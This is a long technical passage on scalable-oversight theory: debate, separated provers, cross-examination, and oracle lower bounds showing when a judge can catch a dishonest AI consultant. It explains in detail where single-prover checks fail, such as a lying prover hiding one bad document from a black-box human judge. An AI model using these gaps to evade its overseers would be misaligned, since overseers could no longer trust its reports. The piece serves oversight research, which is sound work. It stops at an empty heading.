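Like a single prover, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces the result to work that Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published in 1981, long before anyone applied it to AI.

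### Coins in place of an opponent

A single prover also reaches PSPACE if the verifier can ask it random questions, so adding an opponent doesn't enlarge the class. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier's random numbers do the job that Bob does in a debate.

Random choices alone would not be enough. If Bob tossed a coin at each split in the prime debate, he would have only a 1 in 16 chance of following Alice's lie to the end. With sixty splits, his chance would be 1 in 2⁶⁰. The single-prover protocol works because it first encodes the problem as polynomials, so that nearly every random choice exposes the lie as well as Bob's best choice would.

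Feigenbaum describes the history of this idea as the gradual replacement of a clever opponent with a random one. Christos Papadimitriou had already shown that games against random moves capture all of PSPACE if the referee only has to tell a winning chance of at least one half from a smaller one. But those two chances can be so close that no practical number of games would tell them apart. Lund, Shamir and their colleagues opened a gap between them, so that a truthful prover wins at least two thirds of the time and a lying one at most one third.

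When Irving and colleagues contrast NP with PSPACE, they are thus comparing a consultant who takes no questions with a debate. The contrast disappears once the judge can question the consultant at length. Debate still makes the judge's job much simpler, because the judge needs no randomness or finite-field arithmetic and always reaches the right verdict if the honest side plays well. But the judge has to rely on one side being honest.

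Competition probably does add power when the exchange is short. Suppose Alice claims that a contract has no contradictions. If it has one, Bob can use a single message to name the circumstances in which its terms conflict, and the judge can check them. Without Bob, Alice probably can't prove such claims in general by answering a fixed number of random questions, and extra rounds don't help as long as their number stays fixed. But Irving and colleagues point out that each extra turn in a debate of fixed length moves it one step up the series of complexity classes between NP and PSPACE.

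The three-round experiments with language models look more like these short exchanges than like the unlimited ones behind the PSPACE results. So theory gives a reason to expect a short debate to beat a short consultancy when the wrong answer has a flaw that is hard to find but easy to check, provided the honest debater finds it.

### How little the judge has to read

An opponent can also greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who is too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates, and prove that the voter can still tell who won if the debate has the right format. For a question of length *n*, the voter tosses a number of coins proportional to log *n* and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the debate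 is. Such a voter can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The debaters make this possible by writing their moves in an error-correcting code, so that any change to a move changes a large share of its bits. After the last move, the debater arguing for "yes" adds a proof that a judge who read the whole debate would have ruled in that debater's favour, or that the opponent had encoded a move badly. The voter spot-checks this proof. If the right answer is "yes" and its advocate plays well, the voter always accepts it. The voter has a limited chance of error when the right answer is "no", which repeated checks can reduce.

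*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) achieves something similar without coins. Suppose the judge's procedure for deciding a debate is a circuit of *m* logic gates, each with two inputs. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then three of Alice's bits, which give the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

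Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge a fixed piece of advice for each length of question.) If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. Condon's voter seems to read fewer only because Condon and colleagues don't count the bits of the question itself, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. Proving that debate ever needs much more reading than this would be hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a lower bound of log₂ *n* + 6 for any problem in NP would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates, and the best bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*.

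These results reduce only the amount the verifier has to read. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob still has to find the wrong one. A person acting as the verifier would also have to judge one step of an argument without its context. That is easy when the step is a logic gate, whose meaning is fixed, but much harder when it is a sentence in ordinary language.

### Separation

In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions begin, they cannot communicate with each other or hear the verifier's exchanges with the others. They all want the verifier to accept, and they may all be dishonest. The verifier can check their answers against each other, like a detective who interviews two suspects in separate rooms.

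The clause-and-variable test, which *AM with Multiple Merlins* (2014) calls the clause/variable game, shows what a second prover adds. The provers claim that some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The verifier runs the test as follows.

1. It picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of the three variables in it.
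2. It picks one of those three variables at random and asks the second prover for its value.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the variable they share.

If a satisfying assignment exists, both provers can answer from it and will always pass.

Suppose a formula consists of all eight clauses that three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, can form, from "*x* or *y* or *z*" to "not *x* or not *y* or not *z*". Every assignment violates exactly one of the eight. If all three variables are true, for example, the last clause fails. If the provers agree to answer as if all three were true, they pass unless the verifier picks that clause. The first prover then has to change a value to satisfy the clause, so it says that *z* is false. The second prover doesn't know which clause the verifier picked, so if asked about *z*, it says true. The verifier catches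 the provers with probability 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24, and no other plan gives them a better chance of passing.

The same reasoning works for longer lists. The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its answers amount to an assignment fixed before the test began. If it answers at random, the argument applies to each possible outcome of its coin flips. Suppose every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses. Then with probability at least 1/10 the verifier picks a clause that the second prover's assignment violates. The first prover's answers must either violate the clause too, which exposes the lie at once, or differ from the second prover's on at least one of the three variables. The verifier picks such a variable with probability at least 1/3, so it catches the lie with probability at least 1/30. After 100 successive rounds, the provers' chance of escape is at most (29/30)¹⁰⁰,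 or about 3%. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, point out that in repeated tests of this kind the provers may talk to each other between rounds, because they still don't know the verifier's next random choice.

A single prover who hears both questions can always pass. When the verifier picks the clause "not *x* or not *y* or not *z*", the prover says that *x* and *y* are true and *z* is false, and it repeats that *z* is false if asked about it next. Asking about *z* first doesn't help, because the prover can say that *z* is true and then, once it sees the clause, say that *x* is false. No assignment satisfies all eight clauses, but the prover passes every round because it can change its assignment between rounds.

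The 10% matters because, if the best assignment violated only one clause in a million, the test might catch the provers only once in three million rounds. Theorists therefore rewrite the list first. The PCP theorem shows how to turn any list of clauses into a new one that is satisfiable if the original was, and otherwise has at least some fixed fraction of its clauses violated by every assignment.

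### From short lists to NEXP

For a short list of clauses, the provers could have sent the satisfying assignment in a single message. Separating the provers adds power when the proof is too long to send. In the tiling problem from the first section, nobody can write out a layout of 10⁶⁰ tiles. But the verifier can name any position with two thirty-digit numbers, ask one prover about that tile and its neighbours, and ask the other about one of those tiles.

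A bad layout may have only one mismatch in the whole floor, so the provers again have to encode the layout. In the method of Babai and colleagues, the provers turn the exponentially long proof into a polynomial in which no variable has an exponent above 1. When only one variable changes, the values of such a polynomial lie on a straight line. The verifier checks this at randomly chosen points to test whether the provers' answers come from a function close to a polynomial of this kind. It then uses the sum-check protocol to verify that the encoded proof has no errors. The last step requires the polynomial's value at a random point, which the verifier can't compute itself, so it asks the provers. If their function differs from such a polynomial at a small fraction of points, the chance of accepting a false claim rises by at most that fraction.

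This gives separated provers all of NEXP. They can't go beyond it, because a list of the provers' answers to every possible question is an exponentially long proof, and a machine with exponential time can check it against every possible outcome of the verifier's coin tosses. The result is known as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. Two provers are enough, since Ben-Or and his colleagues had shown that adding more doesn't increase the power of the proofs.

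Babai and colleagues attribute the extra power to the difference between a prover who can adapt its answers and a fixed table of answers. A single prover can base each answer on all the earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier can put all its questions to one prover and repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the other. The second prover sees that question without its context, so it can only answer as a fixed table would. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover gives even one answer that differs from the table, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/100. It can repeat the procedure until the chance of missing a lie is negligible.

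The verifier still needs randomness when there is more than one prover. If the provers could predict its questions, they could agree on consistent answers in advance, and questioning them separately would give the verifier no more power than reading a single written message.

The result also depends on the provers sharing nothing that could link their answers during the test. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that an honest pair can prove far more if they share entangled quantum particles. Such a pair can prove exactly the "yes" answers that some computer program would eventually confirm, however long it takes. This result is called MIP* = RE.

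### Private questions and forgetful debaters

In a refereed game, two provers argue for opposite answers, and the verifier, called the referee, exchanges private messages with each of them. As in rock-paper-scissors, a prover with a predictable plan may lose, so the provers choose their strategies partly at random.

Feigenbaum reports that Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian determined which problems the referee can decide in such games. With one private question to each player and one answer from each, the referee can decide every problem in PSPACE, for which public debate seems to need many turns. With polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide exactly the problems in EXP. The upper bound of EXP follows from an algorithm, published by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo in 1992, that finds the best strategies for a two-player game in time polynomial in the number of positions, as long as both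 players remember everything they have seen and done. A refereed game has exponentially many positions, so the algorithm can solve it in exponential time.

The referee can settle harder problems when one player is forgetful. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games in which a player may forget earlier moves. If only the player arguing for "yes" forgets, the referee can settle exactly the problems in NEXP. If only the player arguing for "no" forgets, the class is coNEXP, in which the "no" answers are the ones with exponentially long proofs. Forgetting has much the same effect as questioning two provers in separate rooms, because a player who can't remember earlier questions can't fit its answers to them, and the referee can treat it like a fixed table of answers.

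### Cross-examination

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020, after working with colleagues at OpenAI on debates between people about physics puzzles. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using words ambiguously. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10: three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if Bob challenges the first figure, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each answer sounds reasonable, but together they count 5 twice.

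Cross-examination lets Bob question copies of Alice who don't know what has happened in the debate since they were copied. He asks one what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says the range excludes 5, only 7 is left, so Bob attacks the second figure. If it says both ranges include 5, he attacks the addition. If the copies give different meanings, or Alice later uses another one, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

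The clause test can show why this reaches NEXP. Suppose a short rule generates exponentially many clauses, and Alice claims that some assignment satisfies them all. Bob names one clause, and Alice gives the values of its three variables. She loses if those values violate the clause. Otherwise, Bob can pick one of the variables and ask fresh copies of Alice for its value, and she loses if any copy contradicts her.

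If Alice is honest, she and all her copies answer from the same satisfying assignment, and Bob can't win. If no such assignment exists, the answers her copies give most often for each variable form an assignment that fails at least one clause, and Bob names that clause. To satisfy it, Alice has to differ from her copies' most common answer on at least one variable. Each copy that Bob asks about this variable then contradicts her with probability at least one half, so if he asks ten copies, the chance that none of them contradicts her is below 0.1%.

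This argument doesn't need the 10% that the test with separated provers relied on. The verifier in that test picked clauses at random, so violations had to be common, and the provers had to encode the proof to make them common. Here, Alice's copies keep her to a single assignment, and Bob can find the one clause it violates in an exponentially long list. But the judge again depends on an honest opponent, whereas the test with separated provers works even when everyone but the verifier is lying.

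Bob's part is also demanding, because he has to know what Alice's copies will say and find a flaw among exponentially many clauses. Barnes and Christiano justified the assumption that he knows what the copies will say by making the debaters copies of the same model, but sharing weights doesn't guarantee that Bob has thought about Alice's case as carefully as she has. They also suspected that the game has no stable pair of strategies, because a dishonest debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. And copies of an honest debater may disagree about a vague question, so a judge who punished every inconsistency would sometimes punish an honest debater.

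This protocol suits models better than people because a developer can run copies of a model from the same starting point. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses rewinding to let one model take the place of separated provers.

### Which gaps are theorems?

The table compares the arrangements, assuming provers with unlimited computing power and a polynomial-time judge.

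| Arrangement | What it can settle | What the judge relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, one message | NP | The judge's own check |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE | Unpredictable questions |
| Public debate, fixed number of turns | Classes between NP and PSPACE | An honest opponent |
| Public debate, polynomially many turns | PSPACE | An honest opponent |
| Refereed game, one round | PSPACE | An honest opponent and private messages |
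| Refereed game, polynomially many rounds | EXP | An honest opponent and private messages |
| Refereed game, "yes" side forgets | NEXP | An honest opponent and one side's forgetting |
| Two separated provers on the same side | NEXP | Separation and unpredictable questions |
| Debate with cross-examination | At least NEXP | An honest opponent and copies that can't coordinate |

*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post that sorts proposals for aligning AI by complexity class, likewise puts debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. The table includes "at least" because Barnes and Christiano's argument sets no upper limit. If the judge can have either debater cross-examined, the same method also settles problems in coNEXP, since the debaters can swap roles.

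Only some of the differences between these classes have been proved. Joel Seiferas, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that NEXP is larger than NP, so two separated provers can establish claims that no consultant could prove in a single written message. Babai and colleagues pointed out that two-prover systems gave the first efficient proofs for problems that provably have no polynomial-time solution.

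As of late 2026, nobody had proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, or that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. At least one of these must be true, because NP and NEXP are known to differ, but it is not known which. So the advantage of a long public debate over a written consultancy is still a conjecture, as is the advantage of cross-examination over ordinary debate. But public debate and the interrogation of a single prover have been proved to reach the same class, and no later separation of classes could change that.

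Most theorists expect both of the unproved separations to hold, but such expectations can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that deciding whether a list of three-variable clauses has a satisfying assignment takes exponential time in the worst case. AI systems refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation did not settle whether P equals NP or whether NP equals PSPACE.

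## Why does it matter that the judge is a black box?

The proof that one prover can establish everything in PSPACE assumes that the verifier has a formula or program for deciding the question. Nobody has such a program for how a lawyer decides whether an email breaks the law, so the verifier can only show the lawyer an email and get an answer. Theorists model this kind of access with an oracle, which every party in the protocol may consult. Debate can still settle everything that a machine with polynomial memory could work out by consulting the same oracle, but in general a single prover can't.

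A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whichever oracle it is. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that P equals NP with some oracles and differs from NP with others, so no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP. Complexity theorists mostly use relativization this way, to find out which proof methods can't work. AI safety can use it more directly, because a guarantee that holds for every oracle also holds when the oracle is a person. Such a guarantee needs no assumptions about how the person thinks, but it treats their answers as correct by definition.

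### One bad document among a million

Suppose a company has 2²⁰ documents, or 1,048,576, and the judge must decide whether any of them shows a violation of the law. A lawyer can read a document and tell the judge whether it does, so the lawyer is the oracle and each reading is one query. A consultant that has read all the documents claims that none shows a violation, but exactly one does. If the judge asks the lawyer to read 1,000 documents picked at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1,000 in 1,048,576, or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the lawyer would have to read 95% of the documents, almost a million.

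In a debate, the opponent gives the number of the bad document, the lawyer reads it, and the judge has the answer after one query. One query is also enough when the claim is true and no document shows a violation, because a dishonest opponent can only name a clean document, and the lawyer will find nothing wrong with it.

A single consultant can prove the opposite claim, that a violation exists, just as it could prove that a contract contradicts itself. It names the document, and the judge can check the claim by reading that document once, so an opponent adds nothing. An experiment that assigned the consultant each answer in turn on questions like this one would therefore mix cases in which a truthful consultant can prove its point with cases in which it can't.

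As in the clause test, random checks do work when violations are common. If 1% of the documents were bad, reading 1,000 at random would miss all the bad ones less than once in 20,000 attempts.

### Where the one-prover method breaks down

The sum-check protocol also had to find one altered value among a huge number of possibilities, and it did so by evaluating a polynomial at a random point. The lawyer's verdicts define a polynomial too. Give each document a number in binary digits, and let *f* be 1 if the lawyer would find a violation in it and 0 otherwise. With only four documents, numbered by two digits, the polynomial is

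*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *f*(0,0)(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) + *f*(0,1)(1 − *x*₁)*x*₂ + *f*(1,0)*x*₁(1 − *x*₂) + *f*(1,1)*x*₁*x*₂.

At the point (10, 7), this comes to 54*f*(0,0) − 63*f*(0,1) − 60*f*(1,0) + 70*f*(1,1), so the verifier needs all four verdicts to compute it. With 2²⁰ documents the polynomial has over a million terms, and at almost every random point all of them affect the value. The lawyer can't supply the value, because no document has the number (10, 7). The prover can state a value, but the verifier would have to trust it. A contract written as a logical formula doesn't cause this problem, because the verifier can compute the value at (10, 7) from the formula in a few steps of arithmetic.

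Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the verifier uses its description of the polynomial only in the last step of the protocol. An oracle therefore prevents only that final check. The check would work again if the verifier could also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle, as *F* extends *f*. Aaronson and Wigderson say that a result "algebrizes" if it holds with this extra access.

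Debate needs no such extension. In the formula game, the judge only evaluates the formula at values of 0 and 1. If part of the formula depends on whether the lawyer would object to a particular document, the judge shows the lawyer that document. The rest of the proof stays the same, whatever the lawyer's verdicts. The upper limit also carries over, because the machine that tries every exchange can ask the oracle the judge's questions. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore matches PSPACE for every oracle.

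### Changing one answer

Better questions can't solve the problem with a single consultant. In one situation, all *N* documents are clean, the consultant's claim is true, and an honest consultant gets the judge to accept it with probability at least 2/3. In a second situation, the only change is that document *k* shows a violation, and a dishonest consultant sends exactly the messages that the honest one would have sent in the first. For the same coin tosses, the judge asks the same questions and hears the same replies in both situations, unless the judge has the lawyer read document *k*.

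Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the judge has document *k* read in the first situation. In the second, the judge accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − *p*ₖ. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so *p*ₖ must be at least 1/3. The violation could be in any document, so this must hold for every *k*. The sum of the *p*ₖ is the average number of documents the lawyer reads, so that average must be at least *N*/3. For 2²⁰ documents, that is 349,526. If the judge may be wrong only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives 98% of the documents, which is more than a million.

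The calculation holds however many rounds there are, however able the consultant is and however clever the judge's questions are. If the judge interrogates the consultant for a year but has the lawyer read only 1,000 documents, then for at least one position of the bad document, the judge will accept the false claim about two times in three.

The same is true of counting. Suppose the claim is that an odd number of documents show violations. Changing any one verdict makes a true claim false, so with a single consultant the lawyer again needs at least *N*/3 readings. In a debate, Alice and Bob can use the halving method from the prime-counting example, and after twenty splits the lawyer reads one document.

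| Claim about 2²⁰ documents | Readings needed with one consultant | Readings needed in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shows a violation | 1 | 1 |
| None shows a violation | At least 349,526 | 1 |
| An odd number show violations | At least 349,526 | 1 |

Questioning two provers in separate rooms doesn't help either. If both have agreed to describe document *k* as clean, their answers never conflict, because they all fit a collection in which that document is clean. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, proves this with a formal version of the document search. The verifier can use an oracle to check whether a string belongs to a set, and the provers claim that the set contains every string of length *n*. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but the verifier has time to check only polynomially many, so there is at least one it hardly ever checks.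 Removing that string from the set makes the claim false, but the verifier almost never notices.

So the theorem that provers reach NEXP when separated also fails with some oracles. Cross-examination still reaches NEXP, because the judge only has to check ordinary values in one clause. When the judge is a black box, the provers need to compete to reach either PSPACE or NEXP.

### What theorists have proved about oracles

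In 1988, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published the first result of this kind, an oracle with which some claims in co-NP have no interactive proof. Fortnow writes in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that they then conjectured that some co-NP claims have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989, Fortnow and three colleagues proved the opposite. Both theorems are correct, because the sum-check protocol used in the 1989 proof requires a formula, which the 1988 oracle doesn't provide. The four researchers knew of no earlier theorem that went against a published oracle result.

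Fortnow and Sipser built the 1988 oracle to defeat every verifier, so it might have been a special case. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, showed that an oracle chosen by coin tosses has the same effect. In their proof, the verifier must decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length *n*. Whatever the oracle says about shorter strings, any given verifier is wrong for more than a third of the ways to fill in the answers at length *n*, once *n* is large enough. The chance that it is right at *i* widely spaced lengths is therefore at most (2/3)ⁱ, which shrinks to zero as *i* grows. The possible verifiers can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the chance that any of them is right at every length is also zero.

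Chang and colleagues had to change the search problem for co-NP. If a coin toss decided whether each document was bad, about half would be, and a few random checks would expose a claim that none was. They therefore grouped the strings. With 1,024 suppliers and ten documents each, the claim becomes that no supplier has violations in all ten. A given supplier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten violations, so the claim is true about 37% of the time. When it is true, changing the verdicts on one supplier's documents to ten violations makes it false, and the verifier is unlikely to have looked at that supplier.

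These results depend on the verifier being clearly more likely to accept true claims than false ones. Chang and colleagues proved that without this margin, as in Papadimitriou's games against random moves, proofs with one prover have exactly the power of PSPACE relative to every oracle. In the million-document example, a judge could then use just one reading and some coin tosses, but would need trillions of repetitions to be confident of the verdict.

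### Cheaters with limited computing power

The dishonest consultant here may have unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. Cryptographers often get much more efficient checks by protecting the verifier only against cheaters with limited computing power. They call such protocols arguments rather than proofs. If the computation uses no oracle, an argument can let a verifier check *t* steps of work in time that grows only as a power of log *t*.

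Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that nothing similar works for every computation that consults a random oracle. For some computations of *t* steps, the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to *t*, so it saves at most a constant factor over making all the queries itself. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds.

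Limiting the cheater's computing power doesn't help, because cheating takes no more computation than honesty. Barbara and colleagues have the cheater run the honest prover's own program and reverse one of the oracle's answers before the program sees it. Similarly, a consultant that can go through a million documents and argue honestly that they are clean can do the same work while treating document *k* as clean. They also had to show that this attack succeeds for a large share of random oracles, since the usual definition of an argument allows it to fail on a few. The attack works only if nobody can tell a false answer from the oracle's own. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* avoids it by having the oracle sign its answers, so a cheater would have to forge a signature.

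Barbara and colleagues proved a separate limit for claims that some hidden evidence exists, such as a long string that passes *t* tests by the oracle. Even if the verifier can make far more than *t* queries, the length of the prover's messages must grow in proportion to *t*, so the prover can't replace the evidence with a much shorter proof.

### Must a useful proof relativize?

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, holds that an interactive-proof result is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes. Chen and colleagues start from this view in their search for single-prover protocols. The reasoning is that people judge the outputs that matter most, and we can only ask a person ordinary questions and get answers. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is a reason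 to prefer guarantees that hold whatever the oracle can do.

The team offers this as a rule of thumb and allows exceptions. It doesn't apply when the verifier is a program with a known definition. For example, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum designed "self-proving" models, which learn to prove their answers correct to such a verifier. The team also accepts that someone may find a useful protocol that breaks the rule, since methods that don't relativize are often stronger. A protocol that relativizes also isn't necessarily safe. If all parties share an oracle, the debaters can consult the lawyer's judgment as freely as the judge can, but a real opponent may not recognize the bad document.

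The oracle theorems give this rule less support than they may seem to. Fortnow argues that we can't infer anything about computation without oracles from results about random oracles. A random oracle holds a great deal of information, and theorists fix the oracle first and then choose a problem that exploits it. Fortnow and Sipser's failed conjecture is a reason not to generalize from any oracle. The theorems rule out a single-prover method that works for every possible judge, but they leave open whether one could work for human judges.

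### How much a human judge resembles an oracle

The argument about changing one answer works even if verdicts aren't random, as long as one verdict could have been different while all the others stayed the same. A lawyer's verdicts are far from random, since two documents with the same clause will usually get the same verdict. If every violation followed from a few standard clauses, the lawyer could read one example of each and the search would be easy.

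But a violation may depend on a detail in only one document. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions misplaced commas that have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Nobody can tell from the lawyer's verdicts on a million other contracts whether this contract has a misplaced comma. For questions like this, the lawyer and the documents together behave much like the oracle in the lower bound, even if the lawyer's reasoning is perfectly regular.

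Predicting the lawyer with high average accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. The debate protocols in that paper assume that trained models already know a good deal about human judgment. But if the judge had a model that predicted the lawyer's verdict correctly for 99.9% of a million documents, it could still be wrong about roughly 1,000 of them, and a dishonest consultant needs only one such error. The judge therefore needs some structure in the verdicts that makes a change to one of them show up in many other places.

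Low-degree polynomials have such a structure. Barbara and colleagues note that their techniques don't seem useful for these oracles, because any two low-degree polynomials differ on most inputs, so a verifier can easily tell them apart. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for low-degree oracles as a first step towards protocols for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. None of this work shows that human judgment has the structure such a protocol would need.

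### When the judge is a known network

A neural network is not a black box to someone who has its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It computes its output through a long but explicit series of arithmetic operations, which a prover can encode as polynomials. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites cryptographic proofs of neural network outputs, for networks ranging from image classifiers to large language models. If such a network replaces the lawyer, a single prover can in principle prove that the network would find no violation in any of the million documents. The lower bound no longer applies, because changing one verdict would require changing the network or a document, and the verifier has both.

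Such a proof establishes only what the network would output. If the network fails to detect the misplaced comma, the proof is valid even though the contract is defective. A debate before the same network would fail too, because the opponent would point to the defective contract and the network would still miss the defect. When the judge is fully known, a second prover needs some other justification, such as a simpler protocol or less work for the parties.

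Researchers often treat a known network as a black box anyway. The consultants in the experiments of Khan and colleagues address the judge model in ordinary language and prove nothing about its weights. Guan and colleagues use a small image classifier as the oracle in one of their tests, although they could have written out its computation. The limits on one prover apply to such protocols because the researchers designed them to treat the network as a black box.

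A model judge is also not fully known if it relies on anything outside itself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* counts search results, camera and sensor readings, and replies from other software as parts of the oracle. If a model looks up a court record, its weights don't determine the record's contents, so a proof about the weights can't replace the lookup.

The lower bound also requires a question whose answer can depend on a single verdict. Whether a company has ever broken the law is such a question, but whether its documents are mostly in order usually isn't. Chen and colleagues use this difference to build single-prover protocols.

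## Can one prover be made to do the work of two?

The lower bound for a single consultant applies to questions that one verdict can decide. Three papers from 2026 describe conditions under which one prover is enough even though the judge must rely on an oracle. Each result requires a question whose answer tolerates errors, a prover that the judge can reset, or an oracle that signs its answers, but none assumes an honest opponent.

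### Questions that tolerate errors

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues defined a computation that consults the oracle ℓ times as ε-robust if its result stays the same when any εℓ or fewer of the oracle's answers are changed. For example, suppose the question is whether most of a company's million documents are in order, and only 49% are. A dishonest consultant would have to misreport the lawyer's verdict on more than 1% of the documents to make it look as if most are in order.

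The consultant writes down a verdict for every document, and the judge's computer counts them. The judge then has the lawyer read a random sample of the documents. If the list shows a false majority, each check has more than a 1% chance of hitting a wrong verdict. The chance that 300 checks all miss is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the judge catches the lie at least 95% of the time. Three hundred checks would also be enough for a billion documents. But the consultant has to finish the list before learning which documents the lawyer will read. Otherwise it could report those truthfully and lie about the rest.

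A judge without a consultant could sample documents and check whether most of the sample is in order, but would have to read about 6,800 documents to tell 49% from 51% with the same reliability. The list saves so much work because the judge only has to find one mistake instead of estimating a percentage.

The definition also covers computations that choose later questions based on earlier answers. If a wrong answer leads to a different question, the next answer counts as correct if it correctly answers that new question. Suppose one wrong verdict sends a review to the wrong department, where the lawyer then judges every document correctly. The review contains only one error, so if that error changes the result, the review isn't robust.

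Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against accidental errors, but it doesn't help with the search for one bad document among 2²⁰. If *k* people read each document, changing about *k*/2 readings of the bad document reverses the result, and that is about one reading in two million, however large *k* is. The lower bound rules out any other way to make this search robust enough for a few checks to suffice. Searching a large program for a single backdoor poses the same problem, and such searches are a large part of what people want from oversight.

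Robustness makes it easier to use a consultant that predicts the lawyer imperfectly. The protocols assume that an honest prover knows all the oracle's answers. If an honest model gets 0.1% of the verdicts wrong, 300 checks will find a mistake about 26% of the time, and a judge who allows no mistakes will then reject a true claim. If the judge instead makes 1,000 checks and allows up to four mistakes, the honest model's list will fail less than 1% of the time, while a list with more than 1% wrong verdicts will pass at most about 3% of the time.

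### When the verifier can't read the list

A computer can easily count a million verdicts, but Chen and colleagues want a verifier that does much less work than the computation it checks. They use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads a long string at only a few positions and rejects any string that differs in many places from every acceptable one. Here, the string lists the questions the computation asks and the answers it gets. If the prover's claim is false, robustness means that the true list differs in many places from every list that would support the claim, so a verifier that could read the true list at a few positions would reject.

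The verifier has to ask the prover for those positions, and the prover may lie. The verifier can test each answer by sending the query to the oracle. It also has to check that the computation would make that query at that point. If the queries don't depend on earlier answers, the prover can show this with an ordinary interactive proof that involves no oracle.

If later questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover has more room to cheat. A proof of proximity shows only that the later questions follow from some list close to the true list of earlier answers. Many lists are that close, and a dishonest prover could switch between them from one check to the next. To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum for each stage, which is a short value computed from that stage's list. For example, suppose the documents are numbered from 1, all of them are clean, and the prover's list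 is wrong about at most one. The sum of the numbers of the documents it marks as bad then identifies the list. Chen and colleagues use error-correcting codes to build checksums that work for any true list and allow more errors. Sending these checksums commits the prover to at most one list near the truth at each stage.

The table lists the resources each protocol needs for a fixed chance of error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. *n* is the length of the input, *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps in the computation, and *d* is the number of stages of questions.

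| Setting | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | 1/ε | εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n* | Any prover |
| Robust, *d* stages of questions | *d*/ε | *d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | Any prover |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | *n* | Polynomial-time provers |

The first two protocols reduce the oracle's work more than the verifier's. With a million oracle calls, a chain of 100 steps and ε = 1%, the first protocol needs about 100 queries but a million steps of computation. A computation that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can instead set ε = 0.01%, which requires about 10,000 queries and 20,000 steps. If a person has to answer the queries, ε = 1% is clearly better.

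The third protocol avoids the extra computation with a hash tree, which condenses the list into a short fingerprint and lets the prover later reveal any entry but not change it. The prover uses a short cryptographic argument to show that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The verifier then has the prover reveal 2/ε random entries and checks them with the oracle. For ε = 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries and misses all the errors at most 13% of the time. Repeating the protocol lowers this figure.

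### One query to a low-degree oracle

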